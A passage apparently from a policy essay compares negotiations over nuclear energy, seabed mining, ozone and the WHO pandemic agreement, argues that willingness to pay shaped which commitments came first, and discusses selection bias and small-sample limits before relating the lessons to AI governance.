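New outbreaks had not ended the dispute either. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) quotes the head of the WHO citing a hantavirus outbreak earlier in the year and a continuing Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as reasons to finish. These outbreaks were far smaller than Covid-19, which started the talks on the agreement. It seems that a shock can get governments to negotiate without settling who pays.

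The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Its co-chairs reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and planned three more rounds between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The annex was still unfinished in early December 2026, a year and a half after governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement itself.

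### The four fields compared

| Field | What came first | What came later | Who paid | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Reactors and fuel, from 1955 | Limits in 1968, accident notification in 1986 | The United States and other suppliers | Depth for the reactors, shock for notification |
| Seabed | The wider law of the sea, 1982 | Mining rules that most rich countries accepted, 1994 | Mining companies and member states under the 1982 terms, with much less required in 1994 | Distribution |
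| Ozone | Exchange of research in 1985, limits in 1987 | The fund, 1990 | Rich countries | Depth for the first limits, distribution for China and India |
| Pandemics | Outbreak reporting, 2005 | Rules on flu samples in 2011, wider sharing still unfinished | Companies for flu, not settled for the rest | Distribution |

The kind of commitment alone can't decide which agreements come first, because the order varies too much between fields. Benefits came first for nuclear energy, while limits came before money for ozone. The order depended more on whether somebody was willing to pay, and whether the countries asked to give something up could do better by staying out.

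### How four chosen cases can mislead

These four cases are famous because governments negotiated over them for years and mostly reached an agreement, which already makes them unusual. Suppose there are ten subjects on which any deal would be lopsided. Governments never start talks on seven of them, and reach agreement on the other three after ten years each. A historian who studies only the treaties will conclude that lopsided terms delay agreement by ten years, when in most cases they prevented it. This is why Fearon recommends sampling whole subjects instead of negotiations or treaties.

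There are also only four cases. If each had an even chance of supporting the distributional explanation, whether or not it was true, at least three would support it 31% of the time. Only two clearly do, and ozone partly does.

Knowing the outcome can also easily bias how people judge the terms. Anyone who knows that the pandemic annex is late will notice how lopsided the proposals are, but might have called the same proposals similar if governments had agreed in a month. In a stricter test, researchers would compare the opening proposals in each field without knowing how long the talks took.

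Even the order depends on the starting date. In the nuclear case, governments proposed limits before benefits if the story begins with the first American proposal in 1946, but benefits came first if it begins in 1953. The cases have also influenced each other, as the American worry about the ozone fund and climate talks shows, so they are not four independent tests.

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) examined the negotiations behind 168 agreements and found that how long they took depended partly on whether someone other than a government made the first proposal. None of the three explanations here includes that factor, yet it could matter for AI, where companies and campaigners write many of the early drafts. Bearce and colleagues used a random sample, which is better still, but they tested the effect of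 end dates, not unequal gains.

Finally, three of the four fields had little to do with military rivalry. The ozone fund helped Chinese factories make refrigerators without CFCs, and those refrigerators posed no military threat to the United States. A fund that paid for Chinese data centres would be much harder to agree on, even if the sums and the voting rules were the same.
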